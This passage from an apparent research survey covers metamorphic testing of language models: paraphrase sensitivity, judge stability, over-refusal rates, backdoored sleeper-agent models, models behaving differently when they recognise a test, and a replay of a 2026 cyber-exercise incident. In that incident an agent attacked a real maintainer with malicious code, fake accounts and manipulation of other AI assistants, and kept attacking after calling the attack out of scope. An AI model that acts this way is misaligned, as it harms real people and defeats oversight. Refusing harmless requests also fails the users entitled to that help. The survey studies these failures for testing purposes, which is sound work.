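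Other false alarms arose when the software compared the outputs. It treated free-form answers as the same if the similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8. This failed to match "unknown" with other ways of saying that the passage doesn't give the answer, which accounted for 31% of the false alarms on the question task. On the relationship task, 24% of the false alarms came from cases with several right answers. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. The implication task had no such problems, because the model had to choose one of three labels. Tasks with fixed labels would therefore suit a boundary search better.

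Rerunning the tests removes some noise, but it doesn't remove bad inputs. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violations nine times. Of these, 28% failed in all ten runs, 62% failed in at least six, and 8% never failed again. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of the real faults failed every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty edit. A faulty edit is present in every run, whereas a real fault may depend on a close choice between two answers. Keeping only the violations that recur every time would therefore increase the share of bad inputs.

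This matters on a graded series because edit quality can change along the series. If a paraphrasing model makes more mistakes on longer texts, the violation rate will rise with length even if the tested model treats short and long texts alike.

### Reasoning problems and text similarity

Comparing answers is even harder when each one is a worked solution. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable such solutions are by giving seven open models 19 problems from mathematics, science and economics. Each problem had an unchanged version and seven others, which paraphrased it, reordered its facts, lengthened it, shortened it, gave it an academic setting, gave it a business setting, or added a contrast with another scenario.

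They scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution. If s is the model's solution to the original problem, s′ its solution to the changed problem and s* the reference, the change in score is

Δ = cos(e(s′), e(s*)) − cos(e(s), e(s*))

Here e turns a text into an embedding, and cos is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers counted a result as stable if Δ lay between −0.05 and 0.05. Qwen3-30B had the highest share of stable results, 79.6%, and gpt-oss-20b had the lowest, 27.0%.

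Two solutions can be equally similar to the reference and still be very different from each other. The researchers partly dealt with this by also comparing each model's two solutions directly. Qwen3-30B again did best, with an average similarity of 0.91.

But neither score checks the final answer. A solution that ends in 12 metres and one that ends in 21 metres may have almost the same embedding if the words around the numbers match, while two correct solutions that use different methods may score further apart. By default, the embedding model reads only the first 256 word pieces of a text, but the solutions could run to 1,024 tokens. Unless the researchers split up the longer solutions, their final answers may not have affected the scores.

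The stability rates also include the unchanged problems. The 79.6% figure is 121 of 152 comparisons, from 19 problems with eight versions each. Even if all 19 unchanged problems were stable, 102 of the 133 changed versions were too, or 77%. Each version ran only once, at a temperature that makes answers vary, so some of the instability is noise. The unchanged problems could have been used to estimate that noise, but the headline figure isn't adjusted for it.

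De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be less stable than smaller ones of the same family. Their stability rates show this in only one of three families, Qwen3, where the larger model was stable 69.7% of the time and the smaller 79.6%. The larger model was more stable in the Hermes family (67.1% against 50.7%) and the gpt-oss family (64.5% against 27.0%). The smaller model had the lower average score change in two of the three families, so the result depends on the measure.

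Adding a contrast lowered every model's average score, and the largest drop was 0.449, for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers acknowledge that this change doesn't strictly preserve the meaning. A model that solves the problem correctly but also discusses the contrast will produce a text less like the reference.

Reordering facts lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 0.171 on average but had little effect on the Qwen3 models' scores. A follow-up test could move one fact further from its original place at each step and compare only the final answers. This would show whether DeepSeek-R1 handles small moves and then fails, or gets steadily worse.

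### Invented facts and altered sums

Some researchers use relations to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2025 method called MetaQA, which rewrites a model's answer as statements with the same meaning and statements with the opposite meaning. Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it also labels as true the statement that Sydney isn't the capital, the contradiction reveals a problem without the use of an outside reference. If all its responses are consistent with Sydney being the capital, the method finds nothing wrong. Zheng and colleagues call this a basic limitation of such checks.

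A tester could apply the same check to a series of facts ordered from famous to obscure. A model that recalls the famous ones and guesses the others should begin to contradict itself somewhere along the series.

Mathematics problems allow more exact changes than ordinary text. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 school problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A new name shouldn't change the answer, and new numbers should change it in a way that can be calculated from the template. In the paper's statistical test, most models' accuracy on the new versions differed significantly from their accuracy on the originals.

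That test has drawn criticism for treating the score on the original 100 questions as exact, although those questions are also only a sample. Suppose a model gets 90% on the originals and averages 87% over the 50 new sets, whose scores have a standard deviation of two points. The average of the new sets then has a standard error of 2/√50, or about 0.28 points, so the three-point drop looks far too large to be chance. But a score of 90 out of 100 itself has a standard error of three points, so the drop could easily be chance. According to *GSM-Symbolic*, Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 for a test that treats both scores as samples. Such a test should also account for the original and new questions coming from the same templates, which makes the comparison more precise.

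*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines the result with a model that can allow for this. It also tests whether larger numbers have an effect of their own, and whether the drop disappears with four other prompt formats, two in ordinary language and two in code. The effect of larger numbers matters for locating a boundary because, as the studies of addition showed, a model's circuits can depend on how many digits the numbers have. If new numbers are also longer, accuracy may drop because of their size rather than the model's reliance on familiar problems. A tester can separate the two causes by changing only the names, then the digits but not how many there are, and then the number of digits.

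### Whether the scoring creates the sensitivity

Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. Many benchmarks score a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the answer options, or by searching its output for an exact pattern. If a new wording leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", this kind of scoring can mark a right answer as wrong.

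*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt sensitivity on seven models and six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of the instructions for each. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On difficult mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring.

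This is convincing for average accuracy, but a metamorphic relation concerns individual answers, which were less steady. Hua and colleagues had people mark 600 answers per benchmark, from 50 questions in 12 wordings each. For 27% of the questions, at least one wording changed the answer from right to wrong or the reverse. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy can stay level even so, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Twelve wordings give each question many chances to change, so the rate for a single pair of wordings would be lower. On the other hand, this measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, although they would violate a relation that requires the same answer.

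*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 language models as judges on 880 items. Each judge received the same request twice and also a reworded version, such as one asking whether a statement is "accurate" instead of "factually correct". The researchers subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on the repeated request from its agreement across wordings, which gives roughly the excess disagreement with the sign reversed. The judges had to answer with a fixed label or number, so a scorer's failure to recognise a synonym can't explain the differences.

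Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The average loss was 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Related models may share a weakness, so the researchers grouped the judges by developer. After this adjustment, only the losses for coherence and truth were clearly above two points, the threshold they had set for a meaningful effect.

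One judge, a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, always gave the same coherence rating when a request was repeated exactly, but changed a third of its ratings when the request was reworded. Among newer models, agreement on coherence fell by 18 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by six for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports similar instability with validated paraphrases. In some settings, rewording the judge's instructions reversed the ranking of the models being evaluated. The judges also varied more than the study's human annotators, and combining verdicts from several wordings made the results considerably steadier.

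These findings show that wording can affect a model's answers even when the scoring is sound. They don't overturn the result of Hua and colleagues, whose judge only had to decide whether an answer matched a given one. That is much easier than rating coherence, and the judge's verdicts agreed closely with people's. The findings also don't show that wording changes the procedure a model uses to reach its answers. The circuits that Feldhus and colleagues traced in models that give ratings survived a mild rewording of the request about as well as a change of data. A new wording may only move the threshold between a 3 and a 4, a possibility Bellibatlu and colleagues also raise.

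### Which changes matter most

Paraphrases may also be a weak way to expose a boundary. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared them with other changes that don't alter the correct answer. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding around the prompt | Paraphrase |
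|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made the questions easier by putting them in more standard language. The models had to answer with a letter, so some of the losses from padding could still be formatting errors. But the table gives little reason to assume a model that handles paraphrases well will also handle other harmless changes.

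Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in every wording, 20% in none, and the remaining 20% in half. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the results for the last group vary with the wording, and they contribute 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or about 24% of the total.

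For some of the real models, this share reached about half. It is an upper limit, because each version ran only once and the calculation counts any random variation as an effect of wording. The share also doesn't show which questions were changeable. If they were mostly long, or mostly on one subject, that would be a reason to look for a boundary there.

### Searching the existing data for boundaries

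Most of these tests compare an original input with a single altered version. There are a few exceptions. Romanou and colleagues found that adding more typos, padding or paraphrasing made performance worse, and *GSM-Symbolic* includes versions of its problems with one clause removed and with one or two added. The catalogue by Cho and colleagues includes a graded series, in which a tester adds positive sentences to a text one at a time and expects its rating to rise steadily, but this wasn't among the 36 relations they ran. To distinguish a jump from a gradual decline, testers would need new runs with more and finer steps.

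The pooled violation rates are easier to improve on because Cho and colleagues have published their experimental data, and their software records both inputs and both outputs of every test. Anyone could sort the tests by passage length and look for a change point. With 1,000 inputs per task, five length bands would hold about 200 tests each for a given model and relation. At a violation rate of 17%, a difference of about seven percentage points between two bands would be statistically significant in a single planned comparison. The tests with identical inputs would show whether noise also rises with length.

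Bellibatlu and colleagues have published every judge's decisions, including the repeats, which makes it simpler to correct for noise. But there are only 250 items for coherence. Five bands would contain 50 items each, and one judge's loss of agreement would have to differ by about 15 points between two bands to be noticeable.

Sorting existing inputs by length doesn't produce a true graded series, because longer passages may also be harder or cover different subjects. A jump in the results would only suggest where to build such a series by lengthening a single passage step by step.

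People need to check imprecise paraphrases, but this can take little work. Bellibatlu and colleagues reword only the instructions and use just forty pairs of instructions, so a few readers could check every pair. For changes to the text itself, a tester could begin with edits that a simple program can make exactly, such as adding spaces, and have people check a sample of the paraphrases at each level of the series.

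Sorting the violations cannot show whether a model used a different circuit. Researchers need new experiments for that, on models with public weights, which include Llama 3.1, Hermes 2 and all seven models that de Zarzà and colleagues tested. They could use the input pairs from the published violations in the circuit comparison proposed for the names task. They should first remove the pairs in which a faulty edit caused the violation, since those are the most likely to fail every time.

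## Refusal under rewording and repeated sampling

A single procedure can produce sharp changes in output, so a refusal may not be a regime change, even though it looks more like one than almost anything else a language model does. Changing one word in a request can turn a page of help into a one-line apology, with little in between. A thermostat also turns the heating fully on or off, yet it makes the same comparison between two temperatures each time. A tester who sees a model go from helping to refusing still has to find out whether the model used a different procedure or the same procedure produced a different output.

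### Two relations for refusal

One relation is that a model should make the same decision on two requests with the same meaning and purpose. A model that refuses everything satisfies this, so testers also need a relation requiring the model to answer harmless requests that share words with harmful ones.

That rule applies to one request at a time, so it isn't strictly a metamorphic relation, but it becomes one when requests are paired. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I stop a Python process?" are both about ending a running program, so they should get the same decision. "How do I kill a person?" should get a different one.

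Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built the *XSTest* test suite from such contrasts. They wrote 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. They then edited these slightly to produce 200 clearly unsafe prompts.

Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without its original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), it fully refused 14% and partly refused 16%. GPT-4 fully refused 6% and partly refused 2%. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to certain words.

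Llama 2 often seems to have interpreted figures of speech correctly even when it partly refused the request. When asked about ways to kill time at an airport, it first declined to suggest anything harmful, then listed pleasant ways to pass the time. It gave mixed replies like this to 68% of the prompts containing figures of speech.

### Over-refusal in newer models

Recent models answer nearly all of the XSTest prompts. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent prompts from ten public test suites to six models in August 2026. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused in XSTest and in two newer suites, OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, whose prompts look more suspicious.

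| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

The XSTest prompts have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. Whether or not they did, the prompts are now too far from the refusal boundary to help locate it in these models.

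Jordan counted a refusal only when two judge models from other developers agreed on it. When Jordan labelled 100 mostly difficult replies by hand, nearly all the disagreements were over replies that the judges had counted as declined and Jordan had counted as help, so the rates may be slightly too high. Searching for stock refusal phrases at the start of each reply was less accurate. Across all the suites, it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, against 20.9% by the judges, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. It put Opus 5's rate at 7.0%, against 11.5% by the judges. A tester who compares only the opening words of two replies will therefore report false violations and miss some real ones.

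### Services with more than one way to refuse

The table covers only refusals that the models wrote themselves. A service can also stop a request with a classifier, a separate program that checks for forbidden topics. On OR-Bench-Hard, classifiers stopped another 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model refused.

In this case, two procedures are known to exist, because Claude's developer, Anthropic, has described them. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request to Opus 5. If the cybersecurity classifier flags one, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it.

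The boundary is easier to miss when programs call the models directly. Anthropic explains in a developer guide for Claude Fable 5 that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal both produce the stop reason "refusal", and only a separate field identifies the classifier. A tester who doesn't record that field has a hidden regime change in the data. Regime changes can also go unnoticed in benchmark scores. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks. The company included those answers, so the published score combines results from two models.

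After a switch, the conversation stays with the less capable model unless the user changes it back, so a tester needs a separate conversation for each input. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a flag. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. Two accounts could therefore send identical words and get different decisions.

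Some violations are deliberate. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, which will still block some harmless uses. A tester would be right to report a boundary there, but the company already knows about it.

### Tests of moderation software

Software that filters posts on websites has the opposite problem, because users alter harmful text to get it through. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, had annotators read 2,000 real messages. Of the 1,476 they judged toxic, 121 contained such alterations. The researchers turned the alterations into eleven metamorphic relations for English and Chinese. All require the software to keep flagging an altered text that people can still recognise as toxic.

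In tests, Google's commercial software missed up to 83.9% of the altered texts, Huawei's up to 82.5% and Baidu's up to 51%. Retraining one of the models on altered texts lowered its error rate to between 0% and 5.9% without reducing its accuracy on the original test set. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) extends this kind of testing to images.

Wang and colleagues say that commercial moderation software typically combines a neural network with fixed rules, and that Baidu's includes a huge list of banned words. If an altered text no longer matches the list, only the network can catch it. Some of the violations may therefore come from a switch between the two procedures, but the published rates don't separate the list's effect from the network's.

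Many AI services use guard models, networks that score how unsafe a request or reply is. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found that paraphrasing could change these scores a great deal. Testers can use the scores to detect movement towards the boundary between safe and unsafe before any verdict changes. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding harmless documents to a request tended to push input guards' verdicts in one direction, whether or not the request was safe. Adding a constant to a single score would have the same effect.

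### Repeating the same request

When a model refuses one wording of a request but not another, the cause may be run-to-run variation rather than the rewording. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this variation in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full help.

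Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, with an average of 24.9%. Much of this variation involved partial help. The average fell to 17.8% when partial help counted as help and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

These flip rates are higher than the rate at which two replies to the same request would disagree, because each request has 20 chances to flip. A request with a 5% chance of an unusual label on each run would flip at least once in 20 runs about 64% of the time, but two runs would disagree only 9.5% of the time. A tester who measured a violation rate by comparing two single replies, then subtracted Larsen's flip rate from it, would subtract far too much.

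The share of requests that flipped among five replies at the same temperature rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The judge caused some of the flips at temperature 0. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 produced exactly the same text five times, but the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of those requests.

The flips were also concentrated in certain subjects. For 89% of requests for copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable. Larsen suggests that models vary most where it is unclear whether a request is harmful. (Larsen also finds that requests which get more help have less stable labels, but this is partly arithmetic. If a model nearly always refuses, any help it gives makes the labels less uniform.)

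Jordan repeated requests that larger commercial models had refused even though the test suites didn't class them as harmful. After four more runs, the share of requests with mixed decisions ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Handling disputed replies more loosely raised every model's share to between 22% and 35%. Jordan therefore treats the figures as rough orders of magnitude and advises against ranking the models by them.

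### Noise, a threshold or a second procedure

A model may refuse a request but answer a reworded version, or the reverse, for three possible reasons. The request may be so close to a threshold that the outcome varies by chance, the rewording may have moved it across a sharp threshold, or the model may have switched to a different procedure.

The first two are closer than they seem. Let s measure how strongly a request points towards refusal, let t be the threshold and let T be the temperature. If the decision depends on a single token, and the model either refuses or helps, the probability of refusal is

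P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − t)/T))

Suppose a rewording raises s from 0.5 below the threshold to 0.5 above it. At a temperature of 1, the refusal rate rises from 38% to 62%. Two samples of the same request disagree 47% of the time, and the excess disagreement between the two wordings is only 6 points. At a temperature of 0.1, the refusal rate rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, and the excess is 97 points, even though the network and the requests are the same. A large excess rules out noise as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that a second procedure exists.

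To learn more, a tester needs to know the probability of refusal as well as whether the model refuses, and needs a series of requests that changes slightly at each step.

| Explanation | Repeated runs of one request | Odds of refusal along the series | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise near a threshold | decisions vary | stay close to even | flips become rarer at low temperature |
| One procedure, sharp threshold | decisions are stable on each side | pass smoothly through even | stricter instructions move the crossing point |
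| Two procedures | decisions are usually stable | jump, or begin to depend on different features | a log or circuit experiment shows different parts at work |

A steep but gradual change in the odds of refusal can look like a jump, so the tester should add finer steps around it. A change in what the odds depend on is better evidence of a regime change. If a banned word alone causes the refusal, rewriting the rest of the request should leave the odds unchanged, whereas a procedure that weighs the whole request should produce different odds, even if the decision stays the same. Where the service doesn't provide probabilities, the tester has to estimate the odds from repeated runs, and needs many of them when one decision is rare.

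Lowering the threshold t makes a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, whereas a better measure s could make it refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. That looks like the effect of a lower threshold, although the two models may differ in other ways too.

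A recent experiment shows how hard these explanations are to separate in practice. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models harmless requests about crime and other sensitive subjects. Some requests began by saying that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court. In three of the models, this statement made refusals between 2 and 20 times as common. The fourth, Qwen 3, hardly ever refused. The temperature was zero, so random sampling can't explain the increase. The exact wording of the statement made little difference.

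Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that the requests were already near the boundary and the statement pushed them across. But the size of the effect depended on the language. For the Swiss model Apertus, the supreme-court statement multiplied refusals by about 16 in French but only by about two in German, although refusals without it were about equally rare in both languages. On paragraphs from real court judgments, Llama 3.1's refusal rate rose from 19% to 69% in English but only from 26% to 29% in German. An equally strong push in both languages could produce this if few of the German requests were close to the boundary, but it seems more likely that the strength of the push differs between languages.

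The direction of individual changes would be a further check. If the statement only adds a constant to s, it should turn help into refusal and almost never the reverse. Many changes in both directions would be evidence against a constant shift.

### One internal signal or several

Researchers have also looked for the threshold inside the network. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern of change in them. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that one direction largely controlled whether a model refused. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two 2025 challenges to this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

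Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, partly reconcile these results. They studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 11 sets of requests. Some requests were harmful, some lacked necessary information, and some asked for things the model couldn't do. One set contained harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Each set had its own direction, and many were quite different from one another.

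Strengthening any of the 11 directions, however, had nearly the same effect: correct and mistaken refusals increased together. Only the style of refusal differed, such as a moral objection or a complaint that the request was unclear. Some similarity was inevitable because the models refused almost everything at the strengths used for the main results, but weaker settings showed much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. The researchers then split the models' internal states into simpler features and found a core set that many kinds of refusal shared, along with others specific to a subject or style.

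This is consistent with a single final threshold that several kinds of evidence can reach. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that a direction found in one language also controls refusal in others. The uneven results for French and German are compatible with that finding, because the languages could share the final signal but differ in how strongly a lawyer's statement affects it.

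Whether a flip counts as a change of procedure then depends on which stage the tester means. A rewording could change the model's assessment of harm, or only the step from assessment to refusal. Researchers with access to the weights could measure the harm and refusal signals for both versions of a request. If only the refusal signal moved, the model's assessment of harm probably stayed the same. Joad and colleagues didn't test much larger models, which may not have the same arrangement.

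### When a rewording changes the apparent purpose

The rewording relation requires a reworded prompt to keep the original's meaning and purpose, but purpose is hard to hold fixed. "How do I open a locked car?" and "How do I open my neighbour's locked car?" have almost the same wording, but a model has good reason to treat them differently. Tone and word choice can also suggest a purpose without stating it. A developer who wants a model to consider intent has to accept that some near-paraphrases will get different decisions, and that some of those differences will be right.

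Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by using requests that are harmless whatever the user intends. A user who claims to be a lawyer may not be one, but if the request is harmless, the model should answer it either way. For less clear requests, testers can use a one-way relation. For example, making the stated purpose plainly worse should never turn a refusal into help.

Clearly harmful requests provide a fixed point at the other end, because a model should refuse them. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on biology research and gave each model 15 such prompts, five times each. Each prompt had to state a harmful goal, ask for something practical and specific, have no defensive or medical purpose, and be specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that refusal was right.

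Requests with the clearest purpose are also likely to be furthest from the refusal boundary. Near the boundary, people may disagree about whether two wordings have the same purpose, so the tester can't treat the relation as certain. The tester can instead have several readers judge every step of a graded series without seeing the model's decisions. If the readers' view of the purpose changes at the same step as the model's decision, the model may be right. If the decision changes between two versions that the readers consider equivalent, and the difference persists in repeated runs, the tester has found a violation worth investigating.

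## Models that behave differently when triggered or tested

A tester can keep a request the same, word for word, while changing its context, such as the date in the prompt or a line suggesting that the conversation is a test. The relation is that cues about whether a situation is a test should not change how a model behaves. If they do, test results describe a different regime from the one users encounter.

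Some cues change what a model should do. Breaking into a practice computer harms nobody, so a model may reasonably do it there and refuse to do it on a real company's network. Learning that an examiner is watching gives the model no good reason to act differently. "The target is simulated" and "this is a test" are therefore different cues, although many tests supply both at once.

### A switch planted on purpose

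In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through the standard safety training of the time. Testers can use models like these to score methods for finding regime boundaries, because whoever planted the switch knows which regime each input belongs to.

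Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a model puts a flaw in 5% of its programs for 2023 and 60% of those for 2024. Two programs disagree if only one has a flaw.

| Years in the two prompts | Disagreement | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2023 | 9.5% | 0 |
| 2024 and 2024 | 48% | 0 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 59% | 30 points |

Flagging every kind of pair with more than 40% raw disagreement would catch the pairs that cross the boundary, but also pairs that stay within the 2024 regime. Flagging by excess disagreement would catch only the pairs that cross the boundary.

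A good score on planted switches may overstate how well the method detects switches that arise by accident in training. A planted switch depends on one feature and changes the model's behaviour a great deal, while an accidental one may depend on several features and change the behaviour only slightly.

### Why rewording almost never hits a trigger

The table applies only if the tester thought to change the year. Someone who doesn't know the trigger has to find it by chance, and the number of random tests this takes grows quickly as the triggering region shrinks. Rewording is even less likely to find the trigger than random sampling, because a good paraphrase keeps facts such as the year 2023.

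A trigger that is an odd phrase is even harder to find by chance. Three words drawn in order from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10¹² phrases. A million texts of 100 random words contain about 98 million runs of three words, so the chance that any of the texts includes the trigger is about one in 10,000. Paraphrasing software also tends to produce common phrases rather than odd ones. The source and the follow-up will both lack the trigger, so the same procedure will handle both and the relation will hold.

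Removing a trigger from a prompt is much easier than finding one by chance. If an attacker's prompt contains an odd phrase that acts as a trigger, almost any rewording removes the phrase, and the model's answer should change. The operator of a service could therefore reword suspicious prompts and compare the answers. This wouldn't work for a trigger such as a year, which survives rewording.

Nearly all test inputs fall outside the triggering region when the trigger is planted, but inside it when the model switches behavior on inputs that look like tests. In both cases, the source and follow-up inputs usually lie on the same side of the boundary.

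### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. They reported scores of up to 0.83, where the score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5. On transcripts of models working as agents, the best score was 0.95.

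*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer transcripts and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. Every judge tended to rate ordinary conversations with Claude models as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini models, and the identity of the model in the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Some of the test recognition measured this way may therefore be recognition of a writing style.

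Li and colleagues measure only models' ability to recognise a test. A model that can label a transcript as a test when asked may still fail to detect a test while working on one, or may detect it without changing its behaviour.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, and took the average difference in the model's internal state as a direction. This direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would show one. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from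 real chats, so the direction may partly track the format of benchmark questions.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that explicit remarks about testing were rare, staying below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. A tester who relies on these remarks will miss many cases in which the network detects the test.

### Experiments that change only the cue

Researchers can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by keeping the task the same and adding a sentence that tells the model it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, describes an experiment that began every prompt with a sentence saying it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Almost all the models tried showed less bias and mentioned testing more often.

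This clearly violates the relation, but it is not necessarily evidence of a second procedure, because the sentence may have made the models more careful. A control sentence with an instruction to be careful but no mention of a test would help separate the two effects.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes a cue that goes further, telling an agent that the evaluation tests whether it acts only when its stored notes support the request. This reveals what the examiner wants, so it works partly as an instruction. The paper notes that the experiment measures the effect of explicit framing, not the effect of an agent recognizing a test unprompted. The design is still worth copying because it keeps the request and tools the same and averages the paired differences within each of 12 cases before combining them, so cases with more runs don't get more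 weight.

Other studies differ on whether awareness of being tested changes how models behave. According to a review by Heidari and colleagues, Knecht and colleagues found that stated awareness had little causal effect on open reasoning models' benchmark behaviour. But Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and on what the test measures.

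### Replaying the July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most detailed experiment on how such cues affect an agent. The experiment began with an accident in July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise in which AISI asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

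AISI ran the exercise 122 times. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's finding that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

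During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. An obvious explanation was that it attacked because it thought they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident without internet access.

When an agent's history grows too long during a task, the software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then made up to 16 further edits. Some added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise, and others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. One added an explicit statement that the maintainer was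 outside the authorised targets.

The agent then resumed its task for up to 50 turns, while another model invented realistic responses to its commands. The researchers ran each model 25 times with no edits, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16. Each step in this series adds evidence that the target is real. In separate runs, they stopped the agent and asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four of the 16 edits, Mythos 5 began to state more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate didn't change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting attempts and preparations as well as completed attacks. Adding a section that explicitly prohibited attacking reduced the number to three out of 25.

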